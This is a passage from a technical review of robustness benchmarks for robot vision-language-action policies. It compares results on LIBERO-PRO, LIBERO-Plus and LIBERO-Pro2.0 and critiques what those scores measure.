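RoboCasa-Shift's changes mostly keep the required movement the same or alter it slightly, while some changes in LIBERO-PRO require a completely different movement. Zhou and colleagues point out that a policy can score well on LIBERO by repeating the movements it learned, because the objects start in almost the same places as in training. Their LIBERO-PRO changes the look of the objects, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task, or the surroundings.

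They report that policies with over 90% success on LIBERO fell to 0% in this generalised setting. The zeros came from two kinds of change: position changes, which swap the objects' places but keep the instruction, and task changes, which keep the scene but change the instruction, for example to pick up a different object. *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists results for each of the four LIBERO suites, and OpenVLA and π0 score zero on every suite with both changes. The table averages the results across suites, and its last row is a newer policy from *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

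| Policy | Standard LIBERO | Objects swapped | Different task in the same scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 0% | 0% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 0% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 20.8% | 0.75% |
| Tang and colleagues' reasoning model | 74.4% | 57.5% | 57.4% |

Of the three policies that Zhou and colleagues tested, only π0 fell from above 90% to zero under each change. OpenVLA started lower, and π0.5 still succeeded in about a fifth of the rollouts with swapped objects. Rewording the instruction or restyling the objects lowered success far less. Tang and colleagues report that π0.5 averages 53.3% across all four kinds of change, so given its results in the table, it must average about 96% on these two.

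Smaller movements of the objects also caused failures. When Zhou and colleagues moved the target object in steps, the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 dropped to zero beyond 0.2 simulator distance units, and that of π0.5 beyond about 0.4. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing, the arm still reached for the place where the bottle usually stood and closed its gripper there.

Later results show that many of the changed tasks are possible, so a score of zero on those tasks can't be explained by impossibility. Tang and colleagues trained a general reasoning model by trial and error on the original LIBERO tasks, without demonstrations, and it succeeded in more than half of the rollouts with either change. *SCOPE* (2026) reports success rates of 92 to 100% for robot programs written by language models on the ten object tasks with changed positions.

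A later section covers the debate over whether these drops show overfitting or only weak generalisation, and the next one covers LIBERO-Pro2.0, a successor with its own static shifts.

### LIBERO-Plus, factor by factor

LIBERO-Plus is much larger, with 10,030 changed versions of LIBERO's 40 tasks. The changes cover seven factors, which Fei and colleagues divide into 21 components. The camera factor includes moving the outside camera up to twice as far away, moving it around the scene by 15 to 75 degrees, and turning it by 2 to 10 degrees. The noise factor includes several kinds of blur and fog. The policies in the table were trained on the original LIBERO recordings and not on any LIBERO-Plus data.

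| Factor | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-Fast | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position and direction | 56.4% | 13.8% | 65.1% | 1.8% |
| Starting pose of the arm | 31.9% | 6.0% | 21.6% | 46.2% |
| Wording of the instruction | 79.5% | 58.8% | 61.0% | 69.6% |
| Lighting | 88.7% | 85.0% | 73.2% | 69.0% |
| Background textures | 93.3% | 81.4% | 73.2% | 81.0% |
| Image noise | 75.8% | 79.0% | 74.4% | 21.2% |
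| Object layout | 74.2% | 68.9% | 68.8% | 31.9% |
| All 10,030 tasks | 69.6% | 53.6% | 61.6% | 42.9% |
| Standard LIBERO | 97.1% | 94.2% | 85.5% | 95.2% |

Policies with similar scores on standard LIBERO can perform very differently when conditions change. UniVLA and π0 score almost the same on the standard benchmark, but π0 does far better with image noise and UniVLA does far better with a new starting pose.

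Part of the variation comes from whether a policy uses a wrist camera. LIBERO-Plus moves only the outside camera, so a policy that also has a wrist camera keeps one familiar view. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without the wrist camera succeeded in 10.4% of the camera tasks, compared with 56.4% for the standard version. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the outside camera, three policies still succeeded in 43 to 67% of rollouts using the wrist view, but success fell to almost zero when both views were black.

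The layout score combines the effects of adding extra objects to the scene and moving the target. Several policies' scores fell little when Fei and colleagues added objects, but fell much more when they moved the target. The fairly high scores for reworded instructions are also misleading, because some policies largely ignore the instruction.

Lighting looks like one of the easier factors, but not for every policy. *MINERVA* (2026) describes very small policies, with about a million parameters and no pretrained vision network, that succeed in about 95% of standard LIBERO tasks but at most 6.5% of the LIBERO-Plus tasks with changed lighting. A version with five million parameters did better with new objects but still failed with new lighting.

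To build LIBERO-Plus, Fei and colleagues ran several policies on 14,000 candidate tasks and removed those that all or most of the policies solved. They then sorted the remaining tasks into five difficulty levels by how many of four policies succeeded. A LIBERO-Plus score therefore doesn't estimate how often a policy would succeed in a randomly changed scene. The effect on average scores seems small, at least for OpenVLA-OFT, whose mean over the seven factors was 72.9% in the initial study and 71.4% on the final benchmark.

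The difficulty levels depend more heavily on the four policies. None of them solved any level 5 task, so some of those tasks could have been impossible. *Leap-VLA* (2026) describes a newer policy that solved 53.3% of the level 5 tasks, so at least half are possible. The same policy solved only 80.4% of the level 1 tasks, even though all four earlier policies had solved every one, so a task that is easy for some policies can be hard for others.

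Small details of the software can also change the score. According to *ELMO* (2026), the instruction field in LIBERO-Plus can include text from the task's file name, such as a code for the camera position. The ELMO evaluation removes this text and restores the original instruction. If the text is left in, the instruction changes along with the factor being tested. MINERVA's policies receive a task number instead of a sentence, and the evaluators gave each reworded instruction the number of the original task. The policies therefore never received the rewording, which is the only reason they lost almost nothing on the language factor.

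### Scores in 2026, with and without shifted training data

Fei and colleagues also released training data with changed scenes, so a LIBERO-Plus score is hard to interpret without knowing whether the policy was trained on that data. Wei, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Libra-VLA*, tested their policy both with and without it. *StellaVLA* (2026), *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026), *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Shi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) and Ma and colleagues report policies trained only on the original LIBERO data, apart from any pretraining. Many of these policies start from networks pretrained on other images, text or robot recordings.

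| Policy | Trained only on LIBERO | Trained on LIBERO-Plus's shifted data | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 85.7% | 75.7% | Tang and colleagues; Wei and colleagues |
| StellaVLA | 85.1% | – | *StellaVLA* |
| MachEmbodied-U0 | 82.5% | – | *MachEmbodied-U0* |
| RoboSeed | 80.0% | – | Ma and colleagues |
| Libra-VLA | 79.5% | 82.3% | Wei and colleagues |
| FlowMem | 77.3% | – | Shi and colleagues |
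| Leap-VLA | 69.2% | – | *Leap-VLA* |
| OpenVLA-OFT, joint version (2025) | 67.9% | 79.6% | Fei and colleagues |

The best policies trained only on LIBERO now score higher than the best policy trained on the shifted data, although they are different policies. StellaVLA receives a structured demonstration along with the instruction. This helped most when the camera was moved, where StellaVLA beat a comparable policy by 23.5 points. It gained only 0.1 points when the layout changed, because the positions in the demonstration no longer matched the scene.

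The two scores for π0.5 show the risk of comparing results across papers. Tang and colleagues took their score from another team's test of the released version, while Wei and colleagues trained π0.5 themselves on the shifted data. Training on the shifted data helped the two other policies with scores in both columns, so π0.5's 10-point deficit probably comes from differences in training or testing.

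Training on the shifted data helped the policies much more with moved cameras than with new starting poses for the arm. Fei and colleagues made the data by replaying LIBERO's recorded actions in changed scenes and keeping the successful runs, more than 20,000 in all. The camera angles differ from those in the test by only 5 degrees, and the data include no new starting poses. With moved cameras, OpenVLA-OFT rose from 55.6% to 92.8% and Libra-VLA from 68.9% to 94.5%. With new starting poses, OpenVLA-OFT rose from 21.7% to 30.3%, and Libra-VLA fell from 48.8% to 41.8%.

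After this training, camera moves are no longer a held-out perturbation family, so the high camera scores show that the policies can handle kinds of change they were trained on. The starting pose is still held out, and success there barely improved or got worse. The starting-pose result is more relevant for a robot that will face kinds of change absent from its training.

The most reliable way to compare two policies is to run both on the same changed tasks and count the tasks where their outcomes differ. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) uses 1,506 LIBERO-Plus tasks to compare two versions of a policy called JAM, each with its own baseline. On tasks with a changed camera viewpoint, one version solved 71 that its baseline failed and failed 9 that its baseline solved. For the other version, the counts were 31 and 28, so its camera score was close to its baseline's even though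 their outcomes differed on 59 tasks.

The choice of what a benchmark changes can affect the success rate more than the choice of policy. π0.5 succeeds in 85.7% of LIBERO-Plus tasks, but in only 20.8% of LIBERO-PRO's rollouts with swapped objects and 0.75% of those with a different task. The trained movement is still roughly correct after most LIBERO-Plus changes but not after these two LIBERO-PRO changes, so an evaluator who used only one of them could judge the policy robust or useless depending on the benchmark.

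### How often each change occurs in use

A total score also depends on how much each factor counts. LIBERO-Plus weights every task equally, so factors with more tasks count for more. The camera factor has 1,599 tasks and the background factor 1,076, partly because of the filtering. RoboCasa-Shift weights its four kitchen tasks equally. Neither weighting reflects how often a robot would meet each change at work.

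Someone who knows the site can calculate a more useful average:

$$S=\sum_f w_f\,s_f$$

Here s_f is the success rate with factor f changed, and w_f is the share of the robot's runs in which that change occurs. The nominal condition counts as one of the factors, and the shares add up to 1.

Suppose that at one site the object layout differs in half of the changed runs, the lighting in 30% and the background in 20%. OpenVLA-OFT would succeed in 82% of these runs and π0-Fast in 71%. At another site, people often knock the camera, so it has moved in 70% of the changed runs, and the layout differs in the other 30%. π0-Fast would be the better choice there, succeeding in 66% of these runs compared with 62% for OpenVLA-OFT, although its LIBERO-Plus total is 8 points lower.

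The total score also depends on the mix of tasks. The policy in *Ontology-Grounded World Models for Failure Diagnosis and Closed-Loop Repair* (2026) has a LIBERO-Plus total of 85.0%. It succeeds in over 91% of the tasks in three of the suites but only 66% of the long tasks, which make up a quarter of the benchmark and 57% of the policy's failures. The paper also quotes a total of 85.5% for the policy in *Geometric Action Model for Robot Policy Learning* (2026), which scores 78.0% on its weakest suite. A company that needs a robot for long tasks should expect results closer to the lower figures.

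These calculations assume only one thing changes at a time. In a new building, the lighting, background and camera position would probably all differ from the training recordings. Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT on pairs of changes, with 2,000 rollouts for each combination. If two changes have independent effects, and one preserves 80% of the successes and the other 50%, together they should preserve 40%. The pairs consistently preserved less than independence would predict, so an average of single-factor scores will overestimate success wherever several changes occur together.

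## Tests that alter the instruction, the target or the task under way

Most of the scene changes in the previous section don't change the correct behaviour. If someone dims the lights, the arm should still pick up the green ball, so a policy that repeats one memorised movement can pass. Other tests change only the thing that should alter the behaviour. On the ball board, an evaluator could keep the balls, cameras and start pose the same and change the instruction from "pick up the green ball" to "pick up the red ball on the left". If the arm still goes to the green ball, the instruction isn't controlling it, however often it succeeds at the original task.

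### Contrast sets

Anwar, Gupta and Thomason (2024), in *Contrast Sets for Evaluating Language-Guided Robot Policies*, adapted a method from natural language processing. Researchers in that field make a small edit to a test sentence, often one that changes the correct answer, and check whether the model's answer changes too. For a robot, the evaluator can edit the instruction or the scene. Naming a different goal should change what the robot does, but rewording the instruction or moving a chair that is out of the way should not.

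One of their tests used a simulated arm that pushes coloured blocks around a table. They took 250 test cases and made new ones by swapping the two blocks named in the instruction, reversing direction words, or moving one of the blocks. Reversing the direction words brought the score well below average. In one example, they changed "right" to "left", and the policy kept pushing the block right. They don't count how often this happened.

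They also tested a real wheeled robot that follows directions around a mock studio flat, with 75 runs across five furniture layouts. It coped well with new final goals and worse with edits that should have made no difference. In one layout it reached both of its goals in all three runs, but after a rewording its average progress was 33%. An evaluator therefore needs both kinds of edit, because a policy that reacts to any change in wording would pass a test that only checks whether the behaviour changes. *Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts* describes high-scoring VLAs that ignore changes of meaning but fail after trivial changes to their surroundings.

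Small edits are also easy to make on hardware. Setting up a new layout in the flat meant moving furniture 8.8 metres on average, while all four edits to one layout required about 1 metre of movement in total.

### Policies that carry on with the trained task

In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 new instructions for existing LIBERO scenes. Many of them name an object that was only part of the background during training. They ran each instruction 50 times on VLAs trained on LIBERO, and recorded whether the robot did the new task or the one it had learned in that scene. They also ran the ordinary LIBERO tasks with the instruction removed.

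| Policy | Ordinary LIBERO | Instruction removed | New instruction: did the new task | New instruction: did the trained task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

Without an instruction, OpenVLA-OFT still completed 98.2% of the LIBERO-Object tasks, almost the same as with one. On LIBERO-Goal, the success rates of all three policies fell to between 3% and 10%. The ten LIBERO-Goal tasks share one scene, so a policy that picked one of them at random would be right 10% of the time. In most of the other tasks, a policy can tell what to do from the scene alone.

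Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, measure this property of a benchmark with what they call scene entropy:

$$H=\sum_{s} w_s \sum_{t} q_{st}\,\log_2\frac{1}{q_{st}}$$

Here w_s is the share of training demonstrations from scene s, and q_st is the share of scene s's demonstrations that show task t. If every scene has only one task, H is 0 bits. H is 0.88 bits for LIBERO, and LIBERO-Goal alone contributes about 0.83 bits of that. A policy can therefore perform well on LIBERO while hardly using language.

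The same seems true of some RoboCasa tests. In *LangForce* (2026), a policy trained and tested without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of rollouts on 24 tasks, compared with 47.8% for a version with instructions.

The policies may instead have interpreted the new instructions correctly but scored low because they had never learned to grasp the objects named. To check, Fang and colleagues removed the trained task's object from 15 scenes and repeated the same instructions. The average success rate of the three policies rose from 20% to 40%. The policies therefore had the skill to succeed at least 40% of the time, and the familiar object's presence had caused some of the earlier failures. A lack of skill may still explain many of the remaining failures.

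Fang and colleagues tested π0.5 on a real arm after training it on 20 demonstrations of picking up the middle one of three identical cups and one demonstration each for the left and right cups. The arm went for the middle cup in 8 of 10 trials when told to take the left one, and in 7 of 10 when told to take the right one. With cans of Coke, Sprite and Fanta and the same imbalance in the demonstrations, it reached for the correct can in 19 of 20 trials with the rarer instructions. The policy followed brand names much better than positions, so testing one kind of instruction can't replace testing another.

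A second demonstration of each rarer task helped in some cases. Success rose from 2 to 8 out of 10 both for putting a cup on a plate and for putting it in a basket. Success with the left cup rose from 1 to 4, but with the right cup it fell from 3 to 2.

### When the words are needed

Guo and colleagues tried to remove the shortcut during training. Their benchmark has 75 tasks in six scene set-ups, which gives a scene entropy of 3.78 bits. A policy therefore has to use the instruction to know which task to do. They trained nine policies on 3,750 episodes, then swapped the objects' positions and kept the instructions the same. They scored whether the policy chose the right object separately from whether it completed the movement, so a failed grasp doesn't count as misunderstanding the instruction.

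On tasks that depend on spatial relations, such as "to the left of", π0.5 scored 99.1% for its choices in familiar layouts and 45.5% after the objects swapped positions. π0 fell from 98.2% to 0%. But π0.5 scored only 16% in the familiar layouts when it had no instruction, so it was using the words. It seems to have learned them partly as labels for movements to particular places, and those movements no longer work after the swap.

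Better language understanding did not fix this. Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, correctly answered 19 of 20 questions about the objects in one set of scenes. A policy built on it scored 67.9% for its choices in familiar layouts of those scenes but 6.3% after a swap, so its actions reflected little of what the model could report about the scene.

Guo and colleagues also ran a small real-robot test, in which π0.5 succeeded in 20 of 40 trials with trained instructions and 6 of 40 with new ones. The new instructions involved a different mix of picking and stacking, so part of the drop may come from harder tasks.

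The problem extends to instructions about how to do a task, such as where to grasp an object or which path to take. According to *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026), current VLAs, including some designed to follow instructions better, consistently struggle with these. The paper hypothesizes that the training data cause this. In a recorded episode, the robot's actions change from moment to moment while the instruction stays the same, so a network can learn to use the text as a label for the whole episode.

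### Changing the instruction during a run

*DeRail* (2026) tests what happens when the user changes their mind. The robot starts on one task and receives the instruction for another after a set number of steps. The researchers discard any actions left over from the old instruction, so a long action chunk can't cause a failure by itself.

On tasks from LIBERO-Goal, π0.5 completed the new task in 90.0% of runs when the switch to it came at step 10, and in 73.3%, 52.2% and 34.4% when it came at steps 15, 20 and 25. OpenVLA-OFT fell from 41.1% to 12.2% over the same range. By the time of a late switch, the gripper is often close to the old target, and in the demonstrations a gripper that close almost always goes on to grasp. The researchers also trained a policy to follow the instruction "remain still", but when the gripper was near an object, the policy often reached for it anyway.

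On a real arm, π0 had to switch between a red and a blue block. It picked up the newly named block in 22 of 80 trials.

The correction proposed in *DeRail* also helps to locate the fault. In its simplest form, the policy computes one action for the new instruction and another for the old one, from the same images, and exaggerates the difference:

$$a = a_{\text{new}} + 0.6\,(a_{\text{new}}-a_{\text{old}})$$

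In one set of CALVIN tasks, this raised π0's success rate from 6.7% to 35.4%. A fuller version also corrects for other tasks whose demonstrations passed close to the gripper's position. It reached 45.4% in simulation and succeeded in 52 of 80 trials on the real arm. Neither version retrained the network, so it must already have been responding to the new instruction, but too weakly to override the visual input.

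*LA4VLA* (2026) instead keeps a short command, such as "transport the object horizontally to the left", and removes the image or replaces it with a conflicting one. If the predicted direction changes, altering the image must have caused it.

### LIBERO-Pro2.0

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a successor to LIBERO-PRO, has 22 static shifts and 20 runtime interventions. An intervention may move the target or reword the instruction halfway through a run, but the benchmark never changes the goal.

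| Category | Examples of static shifts | Examples of runtime interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Target or destination moved, narrower opening | Target moved during the approach, destination blocked |
| Environment | Clutter, lookalike objects, new textures | Camera shaken or cut off, lighting changed |
| Observation | Camera offset, lens distortion, image noise | Frozen frames, sudden delays |
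| Execution | Fixed delay or different control rate | Repeated commands, outdated action chunks |
| Robot | New start pose, calibration error | Failed grasp, dropped object |
| Language | Reworded instruction | Instruction reworded during the run |

The researchers randomly chose eight evaluation tasks, two from each LIBERO suite, and used the changed versions of the other 32 for training. Only the changed versions of the eight tasks are held out. Most of the tested policies had probably trained on the ordinary versions, since they succeed in over 90% of them.

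To validate the changes, the researchers had π0.5 run all 1,648 changed tasks twice in each of six rounds and reviewed the videos, more than 82 hours in total. They checked that each change occurred as intended and that the task still looked possible, then corrected or removed the faulty ones. Watching a policy fail can't prove that success was possible, though. On two LIBERO-Object tasks, an object blocks the basket just before the robot lets go, and 16 of the 17 policies scored 0%. The remaining policy, LingBot-VA, scored 100%. Without that result, an evaluator might have judged the tasks impossible. A result so far from all the others is also worth rerunning to confirm that the blocking object was really in the way.

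Across the 17 policies, runtime interventions lowered the success rate by an average of 26.5 percentage points, with a range of 16.7 to 32.5. Static shifts lowered it by an average of 32.1 points. Anchor-Align and RIPT-VLA, two policies from methods meant to improve robustness, lost slightly more than average under runtime interventions. Nominal success rates also did not reliably predict how the policies ranked under these interventions, since FastWAM beat π0.5 in the nominal condition but did worse than π0.5 when interventions were applied.

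Success rates varied widely between interventions, which the averages don't show. π0.5 succeeded in 93.3% of nominal rollouts and stayed above 83% under 12 of the 20 interventions. With a blocked destination, an obstacle in the arm's path or a moving camera, it succeeded in only 16 to 21% of rollouts. One of the static shifts, a change in control timing, reduced the success rates of 15 of the 17 policies to 5% or less. The other two policies, X-VLA and LingBot-VA, still succeeded in 71.7% and 86.7% of those rollouts.

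Rewording the instruction cost most policies very little, but as on LIBERO-Plus, this may only mean that they largely ignore it.

The benchmark leaves out some physical disturbances. It doesn't vary mass or friction, and a "dropped" object appears at a new place on the table instead of falling and rolling. A person bumping into a real arm could cause failures that none of the 42 changes would reveal.

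### The same change before and during a run

Seven of the changes have both a static and a runtime version. The table gives the success rates of π0.5 and LingBot-VA, averaged over the four suites.

| Change | π0.5, before the run | π0.5, during the run | LingBot-VA, before | LingBot-VA, during |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target moved | 73.3% | 50.4% | 60.4% | 52.5% |
| Destination moved | 64.2% | 76.9% | 56.7% | 29.2% |
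| Obstacle in the path | 17.5% | 21.1% | 88.7% | 92.5% |
| Target hidden from view | 76.7% | 92.9% | 93.3% | 96.7% |
| Camera moved | 0% | 16.3% | 6.3% | 60.8% |
| Robot's joints moved | 79.2% | 78.3% | 98.8% | 97.9% |
| Instruction reworded | 93.3% | 94.2% | 97.1% | 96.7% |

π0.5 did better when the destination moved during a run than when it moved beforehand, while LingBot-VA did worse. A static test therefore can't replace a runtime test, even for the same kind of change.

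The pairs don't isolate the effect of timing, however. A static camera offset lasts for the whole rollout, while the runtime version can be a brief shake. The screen that hides the target also disappears partway through the runtime version. Part of the difference between the columns may come from how long the change lasts or how large it is. A cleaner comparison would apply the same movement at the start and halfway through, and leave it in place both times.

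### Freezing the camera

A policy can only react to a change if it uses new images. The LIBERO-Pro2.0 researchers tested this by freezing the images just before an intervention, so that the policy kept receiving an old view. They repeated the freeze in runs without an intervention and compared the four success rates:

$$G = (D_{\text{live}}-D_{\text{frozen}})-(U_{\text{live}}-U_{\text{frozen}})$$

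D is the success rate in runs disturbed by the intervention, and U is the rate in undisturbed runs. G is the difference between the benefit of live images in disturbed runs (the first bracket) and their benefit in undisturbed runs (the second).

| Policy and intervention | Intervention, live | Intervention, frozen | Undisturbed, live | Undisturbed, frozen | G (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, target moved | 5.4% | 0% | 97.1% | 45.6% | −46.1 |
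| Cosmos Policy, obstacle in the path | 9.0% | 50.0% | 97.5% | 82.5% | −56.1 |
| π0.5, camera moved | 16.3% | 38.8% | 93.3% | 85.6% | −30.2 |
| π0.5, object dropped | 65.3% | 19.4% | 93.3% | 88.1% | +40.7 |

Averaged over all 20 interventions, G was negative for all five policies tested, from −4.1 points for π0.5 to −19.8 for OpenVLA-OFT. A negative G means that live images helped less than they do in an undisturbed run, so a policy with a negative G may still use feedback. When the target moved, live images raised OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 0 to 5.4%. In an undisturbed run they raised it by 51.5 points, so G was 5.4 − 51.5 = −46.1. That was the highest G possible at this success rate, because a policy that succeeds in only 5.4% of disturbed runs can't gain more than 5.4 points from live images.

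Cosmos Policy has a similar G for a different reason. With an obstacle in the path, its success rate was 41 points lower with live images than with frozen ones. The first bracket alone is therefore a better measure of whether new images helped, and G should be reported with the four success rates.

An old image might help when the camera moves because it shows the scene from the familiar angle. With the obstacle, the sight of an unfamiliar object may disrupt the policy, but the researchers didn't test this. The image freeze lasts for only one-eighth of the policy's decisions in a normal run, and the policy sees the changed scene once the freeze ends, so the experiment measures the effect of seeing the change late more than the effect of not seeing it at all.

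### Replaying, pausing and looking more often

Another experiment gives clearer evidence that some policies do react. After the intervention, the robot replayed the actions from an undisturbed run instead of following its policy. When the target had moved, the replay for π0.5 never succeeded, but π0.5 itself succeeded in 50.4% of rollouts, so it must have been using the new position in those runs. When the camera had moved, the replay succeeded in 98.8% of rollouts and π0.5 in 16.3%. The task still required the same movement, so the policy failed only because the images looked different.

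The researchers also paused the robot after each intervention, which raised average success by 19 to 28 points for four of the five policies. But with the pause, π0.5 scored exactly 93.1% for ten different interventions, including a moving camera and repeated commands, which is unlikely if each was tested separately. The researchers may have used the same set of runs for all ten, with the disturbance over before the robot moved again. If so, the gain is weak evidence of recovery.

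Processing new images more often had a mixed effect. When the policies executed their whole action chunk before processing a new image, they succeeded in 21.6% of rollouts on five difficult interventions. Executing half a chunk raised the success rate to 24.1%, but executing only an eighth lowered it to 19.2%. FastWAM and Cosmos Policy did better with shorter intervals between images, while Anchor-Align did better with longer ones. Shortening chunks can let a policy react sooner, but this doesn't help if the policy can't produce a suitable reaction.

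### Two or three changes at once

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* also includes 20 combinations of two or three changes. The table compares π0.5's results with the product of its success rates under each of the two changes alone, which is the expected rate if the effects are independent.

| Combined changes | Success with each alone | Estimate if independent | Success with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered opening, recoloured object | 70.0%, 92.5% | 65% | 12.5% |
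| Resized target, new table texture | 80.8%, 94.2% | 76% | 80.8% |
| Degraded images, reworded instruction | 91.7%, 93.3% | 86% | 86.3% |
| Dropped object, reworded instruction | 65.3%, 94.2% | 62% | 17.5% |
| Blocked destination, displaced arm joints | 19.8%, 78.3% | 16% | 73.8% |

The researchers conclude that robustness to single changes doesn't reliably carry over to combinations. Their main evidence comes from tests with an altered opening, which changes how an object fits into or onto its destination. When they combined this with a recoloured object, with mistimed gripper commands, or with both mistimed gripper commands and a new table texture, all five policies scored between 9.2 and 12.9%.

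These scores are suspiciously close to one task in eight. The percentages are consistent with 240 rollouts, 30 for each of the eight tasks, so a policy that always succeeded at one task and always failed at the other seven would score exactly 12.5%. The five policies' estimates for the recoloured object also varied widely, from 63% for Anchor-Align to 87% for Cosmos Policy, yet both of these policies scored near 12%.

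Changing an object's colour can't make it too big for an opening, so it seems more likely that seven of the combined tasks were impossible or wrongly built. For instance, the software might have replaced the resized object when it changed the colour, or the success check might no longer have detected the object. Results for each task would show whether the same seven fail for every policy, but the appendix lists only averages for the combinations. The six rounds of review covered the 1,648 single changes, and the paper describes no similar review of the combined ones.

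Blocking the destination alone reduced π0.5's success rate to 19.8%, but adding a second disturbance, moving the arm, raised it to 73.8%. The other four policies also improved, which suggests a fault that made the combined test too easy. Moving the arm may have prevented the blocking object from appearing, so that the robot faced only one of the two changes.

The LIBERO-Pro2.0 combinations therefore don't establish whether robustness carries over, because some pairs match the independent estimate almost exactly and those furthest from it may be errors. The pairs that Fei and colleagues tested on LIBERO-Plus are better evidence that combined changes do more harm than independence predicts. The remote-control check described earlier would show which of the combined LIBERO-Pro2.0 tasks are possible.

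### Withholding whole families of change

A team can raise its score on any of these benchmarks by training on similar changes. According to *StarVLA-α* (2026), a LIBERO-Plus score measures transfer to changed scenes if the policy has trained only on ordinary LIBERO recordings. A test of general robustness therefore needs a perturbation family that was absent from training.

Training OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Plus's shifted data raised its score on that benchmark by about 12 points, but the advantage did not transfer to LIBERO-Pro2.0. On that benchmark's static shifts, the model scored 59.2% with the extra training and 59.3% without it. With runtime interventions, the scores were 63.8% and 64.3%, respectively.

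Both benchmarks include changes to cameras, lighting, textures and instructions, so this isn't a clean test of held-out families. But the overlap makes the result more worrying. The policy that reached 92.8% with moved cameras on LIBERO-Plus succeeded in only about 10% of rollouts with the fixed camera offsets of LIBERO-Pro2.0, compared with 14% without the extra training. Two benchmarks can use the same label, such as "camera", for different tests, so the evaluator has to compare the directions, distances and cameras involved.

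LIBERO-Pro2.0 then trained π0.5 on five families of changes and tested it on the same five. The training data combined 800 demonstrations with these changes, none from the eight evaluation tasks, and 800 ordinary ones. Average success on the evaluation tasks rose from 47.9% to 70.1%.

| Family | π0.5 before | π0.5 after | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target moved | 61.9% | 68.8% | 6.9 |
| Destination moved | 71.0% | 73.2% | 2.1 |
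| Obstacle in the path | 19.8% | 96.3% | 76.5 |
| Camera moved | 8.1% | 20.8% | 12.7 |
| Robot's joints moved | 78.7% | 91.7% | 12.9 |

About 70% of the total gain comes from the obstacle tests. The average over the other tests rises from 54.9% to 63.6%. The policy evidently learned to steer around obstacles and could do so in tasks where it had never practised avoiding them. The tasks weren't new to the policy, though, because the ordinary demonstrations came from all 40 LIBERO tasks, including the eight used for evaluation.

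The experiment doesn't show whether training on these five families helps with a sixth. The researchers could check this with the same data by training on four families, testing on the one left out, and repeating this for each family. If success with obstacles rose only when the training data contained obstacles, the 70.1% would reflect five learned responses and give no reason to expect a good response to anything else.

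The same issue will affect future LIBERO-Pro2.0 scores. The benchmark's training set has 39,390 recordings of the other 32 tasks, made with the benchmark's own changes. A policy trained on all of them will have practised nearly everything in the test, and only the combination of task and change will be new. Its score will be hard to interpret unless its developers list the families they left out of training and report results for those separately.

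## Audits of what benchmark scores measure

A policy's success rate may fall in a changed scene because its skill only works near its training data, or because it had adapted to quirks of the original test, so the drop alone doesn't show what the original score measured. Jiang and colleagues looked for such quirks in LIBERO, CALVIN, SimplerEnv, RoboCasa and RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark with 50 tasks for two-armed robots. LIBERO is the most popular of these, with at least 79 new papers reporting results on it in March 2026.

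An ideal audit would compare each benchmark's ranking of policies with their ranking on representative real-world tasks, but researchers have not agreed on a set of such tasks. The four checks instead test for reasons why a high score might not be evidence of general skill.

### A small model that can't read

To look for shortcuts, Jiang and colleagues trained a network with 0.09 billion parameters. It combines a pretrained image network with a small output network, and has no language encoder and no pretraining on robot data. On LIBERO, CALVIN and RoboTwin 2.0, it receives a task number instead of the instruction. On RoboCasa, each task has its own network. The SimplerEnv version receives the instruction, because the training recordings contain too many different instructions to number.

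| Benchmark | Small network | Best published imitation result |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| LIBERO-Object | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 98.8% | 99.5% |
| LIBERO-Long | 92.4% | 98.8% |
| CALVIN, ABC→D | 3.24 of 5 | 4.78 of 5 |
| RoboTwin 2.0, randomized scenes | 59.4% | 96.1% |
| RoboCasa | 18.8% | 79.2% |
| SimplerEnv, WidowX | 0% | 97.9% |

On three of the four LIBERO suites, the small network comes within a point of the best result. It identifies each task by number, so it couldn't follow a new instruction, which would have no number. A policy can therefore score high on LIBERO without understanding language.

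Jiang and colleagues compare scoring well on LIBERO to passing a written driving test that people can pass by memorising the answer key. Many people who pass are good drivers, but passing is not evidence that they can drive. Similarly, a VLA that scores 98% on LIBERO may have general skills, but its score can't establish that.

The LIBERO scores are slightly inflated because the researchers tested several checkpoints on each suite and reported the best. LIBERO's rules allow this because the benchmark has no separate validation set. The final checkpoints averaged 95.1%, compared with 97.6% for the best ones.

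A low score for the small network doesn't prove that a benchmark has no shortcuts, since a larger network might exploit one that the small network can't. RoboCasa seems to be an example, because the *LangForce* policy described earlier did almost as well there without instructions as with them.

### Looking up the demonstrations

*How Much of Your VLA is kNN* (Grachev, LaRocque and Moured, 2026) used no trained policy. Its program stores about 137,000 moments from the LIBERO demonstrations. At each step, it finds the 13 stored moments most similar to the current one, with at most one from each demonstration, and blends the actions that followed them. It measures similarity by comparing the camera images, the robot's joints, the instruction, the time elapsed and the recent past. The program is a more elaborate version of the lookup table in the theory section. It succeeded in 91.7% of LIBERO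 rollouts, and its success rate was 27.1 percentage points lower without the instruction.

On 420 changed tasks from LIBERO-Plus, the lookup program succeeded 82.4% of the time, a drop of 9.3 points. Nine VLAs dropped 12.2 to 64.8 points on the same tasks. π0.5 still had the highest score, 85.5%, and the difference between its drop and the lookup program's could be chance. The program clearly did better than X-VLA, which fell from 94.5% to 64.5%.

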